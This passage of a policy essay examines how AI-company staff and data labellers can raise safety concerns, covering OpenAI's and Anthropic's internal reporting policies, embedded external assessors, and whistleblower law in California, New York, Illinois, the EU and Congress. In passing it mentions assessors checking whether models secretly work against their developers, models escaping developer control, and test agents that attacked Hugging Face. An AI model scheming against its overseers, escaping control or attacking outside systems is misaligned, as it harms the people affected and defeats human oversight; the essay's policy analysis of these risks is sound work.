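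A footnote makes this less useful to her. Under it, extended workers should go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". The footnote is part of the rules on misconduct, and it is unclear whether OpenAI wants labellers to do the same with concerns about a model. If a labeller tells her vendor to be on the safe side, her warning goes back through the chain of hand-overs where warnings get lost.

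OpenAI treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include unsafe outputs, gaps in red-teaming and failure to follow OpenAI's rules for handling catastrophic risks (the Preparedness Framework).

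| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Normal discussion at work, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who examines it | An investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or security | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to find out | Whether somebody broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
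| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within two business days (a target) and an update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | None |
| Who may hear of it higher up | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI introduced a hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. It accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing, and Compliance can send questions through it without learning who the reporter is. OpenAI says it can't access the metadata. As with a leak, the details of a report may still reveal who wrote it.

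The policy explicitly says that the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Such a review should work well when a decision-maker lacked information. If an executive approved a launch without knowing that the model had failed a bioweapons test, Compliance can find this out and make sure she is told. The review would probably have done little about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's decision-makers already knew about the testers' unease, and Compliance could have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision.

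This limit is defensible, because a compliance officer is in no position to decide whether a model is safe, and if she could reopen every decision, anyone who lost an argument about a launch would take it to her. But most of the engineers' warnings described earlier failed because managers heard them and disagreed, and this process helps least in those cases.

An intentional breach of safety policy counts as misconduct, so it gets investigators and deadlines. An engineer with evidence that someone knowingly skipped a required test should probably report it as misconduct and say why.

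The policy's examples of misconduct also include using unapproved communication channels and giving confidential information to third parties. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 later involved unapproved channels. Staff may report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first, and the policy forbids retaliation against those who do so in good faith. It gives no such general protection for talking to outside safety researchers, who may understand the problem much better than the police.

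### Anthropic's narrower policy

The document Anthropic published in December 2025 covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI, other misconduct fell under policies Anthropic had not made public. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of painkillers would not normally break the Responsible Scaling Policy, so this channel is the wrong place to report it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other routes for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

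Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously through software from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about him go to Anthropic's president instead. Kaplan would understand a report about a flawed evaluation without needing an expert to explain it. But he would be judging whether the company had broken rules that he was responsible for, and an engineer might reasonably doubt that a founder would be neutral.

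Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members, but it also seems to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate its models. AIWI was still trying to find out how far it extends to the wider workforce. For people hired by "data work platforms" to rate Claude's answers, that is the most important question about the policy.

Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the policy works through internal and external reviews. AIWI described this as a first for a frontier developer, but had no details of what the company would measure.

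### What the other companies disclose

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies on raising concerns by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). All three say they have internal channels and forbid retaliation. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish their policies, but neither replied (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get the policies published. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wouldn't name the company because he still hoped to work with it.

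xAI gave a little more away in a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. It said that it had a policy but kept it private. Asked for the reason, it answered that the policy only applies to xAI employees. That is a poor reason for secrecy, since people considering a job there would like to know how the company treats critics. Taken literally, it also means that the policy doesn't cover labellers who work for xAI through a vendor.

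Microsoft isn't among the six companies AIWI rates. The best public evidence on its channels is the case of Shane Jones, who pressed his concerns about Copilot Designer internally before he wrote to the board and a regulator. His case suggests that an engineer could get concerns heard at Microsoft, but not that anyone independent of the product's managers would review those managers' decisions.

### Who should receive the report?

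Suppose an engineer tells her company's legal department that a manager skipped a safety test, and a month later the manager dismisses her. If she sues, the legal department has to help the company argue that her report had nothing to do with the dismissal, even though its lawyers may know this is false. The company might also claim that the lawyers' notes on her report are privileged, meaning confidential between lawyer and client. She can't waive the privilege, because the client is the company.

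Transformer raised this conflict of interest about OpenAI's 2024 policy, which sent reports through the legal team. AIWI notes that the 2026 version doesn't rule out a claim of privilege either. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest.

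That advice is probably too strong for everyday concerns. A competent company lawyer wants to hear about a dangerous model before it hurts someone and the victim sues. But the company's interests are most likely to conflict with the reporter's when the report accuses senior people, or when fixing the problem would cost a lot of money.

OpenAI has since given its Compliance team the central role, which AIWI counts as an improvement. But the policy doesn't make clear how independent Compliance is of the legal department and the executives. Misconduct investigators also take their findings to the "appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, and a reporter who disagrees with it has no stated right of appeal.

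One alternative is to let staff report directly to a board committee, which has the standing to question executives. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, but the policy gives staff no direct route to it, and Compliance decides which concerns to pass on. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the committee, but only after OpenAI had dismissed them. A board committee is also limited because its members are rarely in the building and get much of their information from the executives they supervise.

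An ombudsperson is a neutral official who hears concerns in confidence, outside the chain of management. The role suits someone who doesn't yet know whether she has a complaint, such as a labeller who wants to find out whether a disturbing answer came from a live product. An ombudsperson can usually advise and mediate but can't order anyone to delay a launch.

Sending reports to someone outside the company removes more of the conflict if the outsider reads them. Anthropic's use of NAVEX doesn't do this, because NAVEX supplies the software and an Anthropic officer receives the reports. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The experts can tell an engineer whether her worry is reasonable, but they have no access to the model and no power over the company.

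These options work better together. For example, the hotline could automatically copy every serious safety report to the board committee and an outside body as soon as someone files it. Compliance could still handle most of the work, but it could no longer drop a report without the others knowing the report existed.

### What the ratings measure

AIWI rates companies on transparency at two levels. To reach Level 1, a company must publish its complete policy, including whom it protects, how it investigates, its timelines and what makes the process independent. Level 2 requires it to publish results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, reporters' satisfaction and independent audits. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only one of the six companies that had published its policy. Anthropic's partial policy improved its rating that December, but neither company had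 reached Level 2.

AIWI notes that this rating doesn't assess how good a system is. A company could publish an excellent policy and ignore every report, or keep its policy secret and handle reports well. Publication still has some direct value for staff, because they can read the policy without having to ask for it. One insider told AIWI of being poorly informed about the company's procedures and said that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

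AIWI also compared OpenAI's new policy with 13 recommendations it had made about the old one. OpenAI had at least partly met eight, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI praised the new deadlines, but OpenAI promises them only for misconduct. Staff still have no figures on how the system performs. Companies outside AI, such as Tata Steel and the chip-equipment maker ASML, already publish their policies, and AIWI notes that many companies regularly publish outcomes too.

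The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies, with separate indicators for the transparency and quality of their whistleblowing policies. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic had described its then-private policy in a survey, including whom it covered, how it kept reports confidential and how it protected people who report externally. Elsewhere in the survey, Anthropic said it expected to share more soon, and it did so within weeks. According to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer the whistleblowing questions.

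A survey like this can reveal more than a company has published, but it relies on the company to describe its own policy. The index and AIWI's rating also aren't entirely independent, since the Institute signed AIWI's campaign for publication.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. No company scored above 35% overall. Speak-up culture was only one of 65 criteria, most of which concerned how companies identify and control risks, so the overall scores are weak evidence about internal reporting. A company might also lose marks on speak-up culture because it describes its hotline in a different document.

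### What other industries can show

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) provides the best-known evidence on whether internal reporting helps. It analysed hundreds of American companies' hotline records from NAVEX, the supplier Anthropic uses. Companies whose staff used the hotline more tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This counts against the common assumption that many reports are a sign of a company in trouble.

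The correlation between more reports and fewer lawsuits doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because good management could explain both. If well-run companies got 20 reports a year for every 1,000 staff and faced two lawsuits, while badly run ones got five reports and faced six lawsuits, the correlation would appear even if no manager had ever acted on a report. Statistical controls for size, industry and past performance help, but they can't capture everything that makes people willing to speak up. A company could provide stronger evidence by introducing a new channel in randomly chosen departments first and comparing them with the rest.

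The findings may also not carry over to AI safety. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, theft or false accounts, where an investigator can often establish what happened and which rule it broke. A concern that a model hides its reasoning may not involve a broken rule, and if the danger takes years to appear, it won't lead to lawsuits within the next year.

The number of reports is hard to interpret by itself, too. Suppose a company has 100 serious problems and staff report 10 of them. If a better channel led staff to report 40 of the same 100 problems, a hostile journalist could write that safety problems had quadrupled. This may be one reason companies don't publish such figures. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside a regular anonymous survey of whether staff had seen a serious problem and whether they had reported it.

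A company can test part of its channel directly. A member of the board committee could file 20 realistic but invented reports over a year, then check whether each reached the right expert on time. If the channel loses one report in five, the chance that the test catches at least one loss is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$$

Staff should know that such tests take place, and the tester would have to step in before anybody delayed a real launch. The exercise would show whether reports arrive, but not whether executives would act on a genuine warning if doing so cost them a month's revenue.

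### The assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the first assignments of METR and the three other assessors that the company admitted in November 2026. They are there mainly to evaluate the models, not to take complaints. But they are independent experts working inside the company, so a worried engineer might well want to talk to them.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
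|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
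| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because staff can tell assessors what the assessors are missing.

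If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This makes it almost impossible for an engineer who isn't on the approved list to warn Apollo confidentially. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but asking for an engineer by name draws attention to her.

An engineer on the list can speak, but Apollo could expose her by confirming her account before publishing it. If she reveals that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo may be able to find the gap itself, because it has access to monitoring records. But if she adds that a manager switched the system off to save time, the records probably won't show the motive, and Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If only three approved employees know about the manager's decision, asking could reveal who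 talked.

OpenAI argues that no standards for this sort of assessment exist yet, and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential details, but the terms Zvi quotes don't let it request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

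*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similarly mixed terms. Transluce controls its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which many employees worry about most. Those results will go unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee if talks with OpenAI's executives fail. The pilot lasts six weeks, but OpenAI's own staff and contractors will still be there afterward, and OpenAI could write the same right into its policy for them.

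Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, on who joins their teams. Transluce reasonably explains that OpenAI screens Transluce's staff to check for security risks and conflicts of interest. The narrow scope is harder to defend. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so an engineer who told the assessors about a skipped test would be reporting a problem that OpenAI hasn't asked them to look for.

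## Whom does the law protect?

An engineer whose company does not act on her internal warning can take it to a government office. Whether the company may legally punish her for this depends on where she works, what her job is and whether she counts as an employee. It usually also depends on whether the company has broken a law, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

### When a danger breaks no law

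Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that such laws might not cover. A company's tests show that its new model, with some coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. To keep up with its rivals, the company releases the model with added safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but until then it is unclear whether the company has done anything illegal. If the company dismissed an employee for confidentially telling a government agency about the tests, she might have no legal remedy.

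The law may take years to adapt to new technology. Napster, the file-sharing service, started in 1999, and American courts took until 2005 to settle whether the services that followed it were legal.

Lawmakers can deal with this in two ways, and California has done some of both. One is to protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, as the United States already does for federal employees and railway workers. The other is to give developers safety duties, so that a company that ignores a danger is more likely to be breaking the law.

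### California's two levels of protection

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and OpenAI as the only one of the two to have also passed the revenue threshold.

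A "covered employee" of such a company may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring somebody. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that this definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

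A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
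- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count.

Few of the dangers that workers have reported so far would qualify. A chatbot that recommended a lethal dose of painkillers to 1,000 people would not qualify, partly because each death would be a separate incident. The sexualised images that xAI's labellers saw would not qualify either.

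Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over her or the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not include journalists or outside evaluators among these recipients, so it gives no clear protection to an engineer who takes her concern to an evaluator such as METR.

Other employees in California must rely on an older general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 made this law more useful by creating new duties for AI developers. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the relevant authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also may not make materially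 false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken one of these rules can report it under section 1102.5.

In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, even a safety engineer would struggle to use the danger clause. The damage falls far short of $1 billion, and if a person directs the attack, it probably isn't the kind of cyberattack SB 53 covers. But if a large company lied about following its framework, any of its employees could report the lie.

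What an engineer can report therefore depends heavily on what the company writes in its framework. She can report a company that promised to delay a release after a bad test and then released the model anyway, but she has much less to report if it promised only to "consider" the result. In 2025 a draft report by a California working group on frontier AI seemed to suggest protecting danger reports only where a company had broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would discourage companies from writing strong policies. SB 53 doesn't go that far, but it still gives companies some incentive to write weak ones.

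### What a Californian can win

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her a lot, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. She can also ask a court to stop the punishment during the case, and recover reasonable lawyers' fees if she wins.

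Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies and a deadline for bringing claims. The criticism about remedies is only partly fair, since the remedies in the general Labor Code also apply. But the fine for retaliation under that code is at most $10,000 per violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million for breaking its other rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The employee's own claim for damages is a bigger deterrent than the fine.

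SB 53 also improves internal reporting. A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous channel, update them monthly on its response to their report, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director the report accuses. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for replying to safety concerns, so the monthly update is a gain for staff who qualify. But an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, and she is protected against retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified and dismissed by the company, and have no claim under SB 53.

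The attorney general must publish anonymised figures on covered employees' reports every year from January 2027. It is less clear what the state will do about the reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make them change anything.

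### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers independent contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a serious danger even if the danger threatens only one person. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section. But it gives large developers safety duties from 1 January 2027, and the general law will protect staff who report breaches of those duties.

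The New York law may not protect labellers who work for vendors, because it concerns the activities of the worker's own employer. These labellers would be reporting a model that another company built. They could argue that the vendor contributes to the danger by helping to train the model, but they might not win.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. The state's general whistleblower law already protects an employee who believes in good faith that an activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. So an ordinary product engineer in Illinois can safely report a danger even if it breaks no law, while her counterpart in California can't.

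### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than any of these American laws. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, former staff, job applicants, volunteers, and people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. A labeller at a vendor's subcontractor therefore doesn't have to prove that she is really the developer's employee.

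The Directive lists the areas of EU law that it applies to. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the Directive to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported an AI danger had to fit it under another listed area, such as product safety or data protection.

The Directive protects reports of lawbreaking, so a danger alone isn't enough. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many serious dangers may also be breaches. A worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and she can report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is very likely to. If her employer treats her worse after she reports, it has to prove it had another reason.

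She can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. She can also go to the press if the authorities take no suitable action in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. An authority has to acknowledge her report within seven days and normally tell her within three months what it has done.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets insiders report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. In their best-practice guide *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. For about its first eight months, people could use the tool to report a breach of the AI Act but did not yet have Article 87's protection against retaliation.

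EU directives set goals that national laws must meet, so a worker usually has to sue under her own country's law. Most EU countries missed this directive's 2021 deadline, and penalties for retaliation still vary by country.

### The bill in Congress

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, would provide one. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and 22 groups later wrote to the responsible Senate committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower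 Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size. It protects reports about violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own managers. A worker who won a retaliation case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

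Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". Under the current wording, a whistleblower must show both that the danger exists and that the company handled it badly, and the company can call any response, however feeble, appropriate. This would be a serious obstacle for most of the engineers described earlier, whose managers listened, did something and went ahead. OpenAI, for instance, could have replied that it had considered its testers' unease about GPT-4o.

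The bill also protects labellers less than it first appears to. It covers a rater employed by a vendor, because the vendor pays her. But the protection for internal reports applies only when she tells somebody who works for her employer. If she writes to the developer's safety staff, who could fix the model, the text doesn't clearly protect her. The bill also forbids retaliation by an "employer", meaning whoever pays her, so it may not stop a developer from ending the vendor's contract because its raters complained. Gitau and colleagues propose widening "employer" to include any organisation that can influence a person's work through a written contract. They have independent evaluators in mind, but the change could also help raters.

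### Could Washington override the states?

Federal politicians have also been trying to restrict state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to challenge "onerous" ones (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and SB 53, by its own terms, gives way to federal law.

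Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the package to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws.

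No federal statute had displaced SB 53 by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but Trump remains president, so it is uncertain what can become law.

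A federal override of state AI laws could weaken whistleblower protection without mentioning whistleblowers. If Congress cancelled a developer's duty to follow its published framework, a Californian engineer who reported that her company had broken its framework would no longer be reporting a violation of the law. A whistleblower coalition's letter, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), argues that Congress must never trade state AI laws for federal whistleblower protection. Refusing that trade could mean getting neither, but S.1792 alone would give an engineer someone to report to without giving her company any new safety rules.

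### Rules that reach labellers as workers

Labour law may protect a labeller more than a whistleblower law she doesn't know about. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers people who work in the EU through digital platforms, online or in person, wherever the platform is based. If a platform directs and controls a person's work, that person legally counts as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

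The Directive also limits how platforms use software to manage workers. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. If a labeller loses her account days after flagging a dangerous answer, she can demand an explanation and ask for a review. The Directive doesn't treat her flag as whistleblowing, but the written reasons could be useful evidence in a retaliation case. The Directive may not apply at all to a vendor that manages its raters without automated systems.

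The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, decided at its 2025 conference to work towards a binding convention on platform work, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. Such conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, so this one could not have protected anybody by December 2026. Once in effect, it will bind only the countries that ratify it. It matters mostly for places like Kenya, where neither American nor EU labour law is likely to help.

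### One warning, five people

Suppose a model gives usable instructions for making a poison and spreading it in a crowded building. The developer, a large Californian company, knows this and plans to release the model anyway. Five people report this to a public authority.

| Who reports | What protects her in December 2026 | Main gap | Would S.1792 help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer in California | SB 53, because the danger could kill more than 50 people at once | No clear protection if the same instructions are already public | Yes, without the 50-person threshold |
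| Product engineer at the same company | The general California law, if she reasonably believes the company has broken a rule, such as one in its own framework | The danger alone is not enough | Yes |
| Rater at a US vendor | State law, which varies: California's covers her only if she is an employee reporting lawbreaking | She may be a contractor, and the danger comes from another company's model | Yes, for a report to the government or to her vendor |
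| Contractor in the EU | Her country's version of the Whistleblower Directive, if she has reason to suspect a breach of the AI Act | The danger alone is not enough | Doubtful |
| Labeller in Nairobi | Mainly Kenyan employment law, which restricts dismissal for complaining about an employer | Her warning concerns a foreign client, and her contract may simply run out | Probably not, since American laws rarely apply abroad |

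If the poison could kill only one household, the safety engineer would lose the protection of SB 53's danger clause, even though the model would still be giving murderers usable advice. She doesn't have to prove how many people could die, but before she reports, she has to judge whether she has reasonable cause for her belief. A chemist might be able to make that judgement, but most raters couldn't, and the danger clause doesn't cover raters anyway.

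The labeller in Nairobi can still send an anonymous report through the AI Office's tool. If the company sells its model in Europe, the Office can investigate it. But the Office can't make a Kenyan vendor renew her contract, so her best protection is anonymity. She may have seen the same answer as the safety engineer in California, but she earns far less and has far less protection.

### Should the law cover more people?

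The main argument for protecting more people is that it brings in more information, sooner. The California working group raised the possibility of protecting contractors as well as employees in its final report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and SB 53 leaves them out unless a court decides that they are really employees. Ganz and Koch would protect contractors, consultants, board members, job applicants and outside evaluators, along with anyone who helps a whistleblower.

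They also want explicit protection for "duty speech", meaning reports that people make as part of their jobs. Without it, a company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a bad test result was only doing her work and wasn't a whistleblower. The argument would be even stronger against a labeller, whose whole job is to give her opinion of the model's answers.

Narrow definitions can leave whistleblowers unprotected, as happened under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary and not for the listed company itself. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court decided that the act also covered employees of a listed company's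 contractors. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls on Congress to widen S.1792 before it passes, which would spare AI workers a similar wait.

Ganz and Koch support the case for whistleblowing with evidence from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits uncover 16.5%. That is encouraging, but fraud is already a crime and usually leaves financial records. An engineer who thinks a model might help a terrorist next year is making a prediction, and nobody knows how often such predictions are right.

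Companies' strongest objection is that protecting whistleblowers could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law without limits could let a disgruntled employee hand valuable technical secrets to a competitor. S.1792 mostly avoids this risk because it protects reports made to the government or inside the company, but not to the press or campaign groups. A secure government hotline would reduce the risk further. The objection is also weaker for labellers than for engineers, since many labellers don't know whose model they are rating.

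Advocates of wider legal protection disagree about whether it should cover disclosures to the press. The analysis of S.1792 recommends protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The best-practice guide, which came out the same month and has two of the same contributors, advises against asking for this in the United States because it would be unprecedented.

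S.1792 should cost companies little, because it requires them only to refrain from retaliation. Some proposed additions would cost more. Ganz and Koch want courts to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes somebody within 90 days of her report. If 3% of the 1,108 people Sama made redundant in Nairobi had reported a danger in the previous 90 days, Sama would have faced about 33 presumed cases of retaliation under such a law. It could have answered all of them by showing that the client had left and everyone on the contract had lost their jobs. So the presumption would help a labeller whom a vendor singles out, but would do little for a whole workforce that loses its client.

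Fines and damages could be much larger. The guide's case for tying fines to revenue is persuasive. Gitau and colleagues suggest up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $5 billion a year, that would be up to $50 million, or 5,000 times California's $10,000. Whether back pay includes equity matters as much to engineers. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. If an engineer earning that much was out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $1.1 million with equity, but only $480,000 to $620,000 without it. S.1792 doesn't mention equity, and the courts haven't settled whether back pay includes it. Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose their visas before a court hears their cases, a harm that money can't fix.

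Protecting more workers would also bring in more weak claims. The Institute for Law & AI thinks California's agencies still need specialist expertise to assess reports about AI. If agencies can't tell credible warnings from baseless ones, wider protection would mostly add to the backlog. It therefore makes sense only if governments also pay for staff who can understand the reports.

### Should whistleblowers get money?

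S.1792 offers no reward for a tip, whereas the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people, an average of about $5 million each, according to Bullock and Arnold. A reward of that size could persuade an engineer to report even if she stood to lose $2.5 million in unvested shares. Rewards would probably also attract many hopeless claims, as the SEC's very low ratio of awards to tips suggests.

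The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, which is hard to copy for AI safety. If a dangerous release breaks no law, there is no penalty to share. Even if a developer breaks SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A reward of 10–30% of that would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the engineer's shares are worth but about four to thirteen years' pay for a rater earning the union survey's median of $22,620 a year. Such a scheme would probably give labellers a strong incentive to report, including some with weak evidence, but do little to persuade well-paid insiders.

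Companies also worry that rewards would tempt staff to skip the internal channel, so that the people who could fix a model in a day would hear about the fault from a regulator months later. But about three quarters of SEC award recipients had reported internally first. The SEC encourages this by treating a whistleblower's claim as made on the day she reported internally, as long as she reports to the SEC within 120 days. An AI scheme could copy this rule, with a much shorter deadline if the model is due for release the following week.

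## Can people still warn in time when AI agents do the work?

Laws and reporting channels help only if somebody has seen a danger. A labeller who rates a single answer can read all of it. But developers increasingly use their models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by running programs, searching files and trying again when something fails. An agent can work for hours or days, and a developer can launch thousands at once, so nobody reads most of what they do.

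Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Each transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many ran to several million tokens. Suppose the average was 2 million. At about 20,000 tokens an hour, which is a normal reading speed, one person would need

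$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 2{,}000{,}000}{20{,}000} = 130{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

or about 65 years of full-time work. And OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests.

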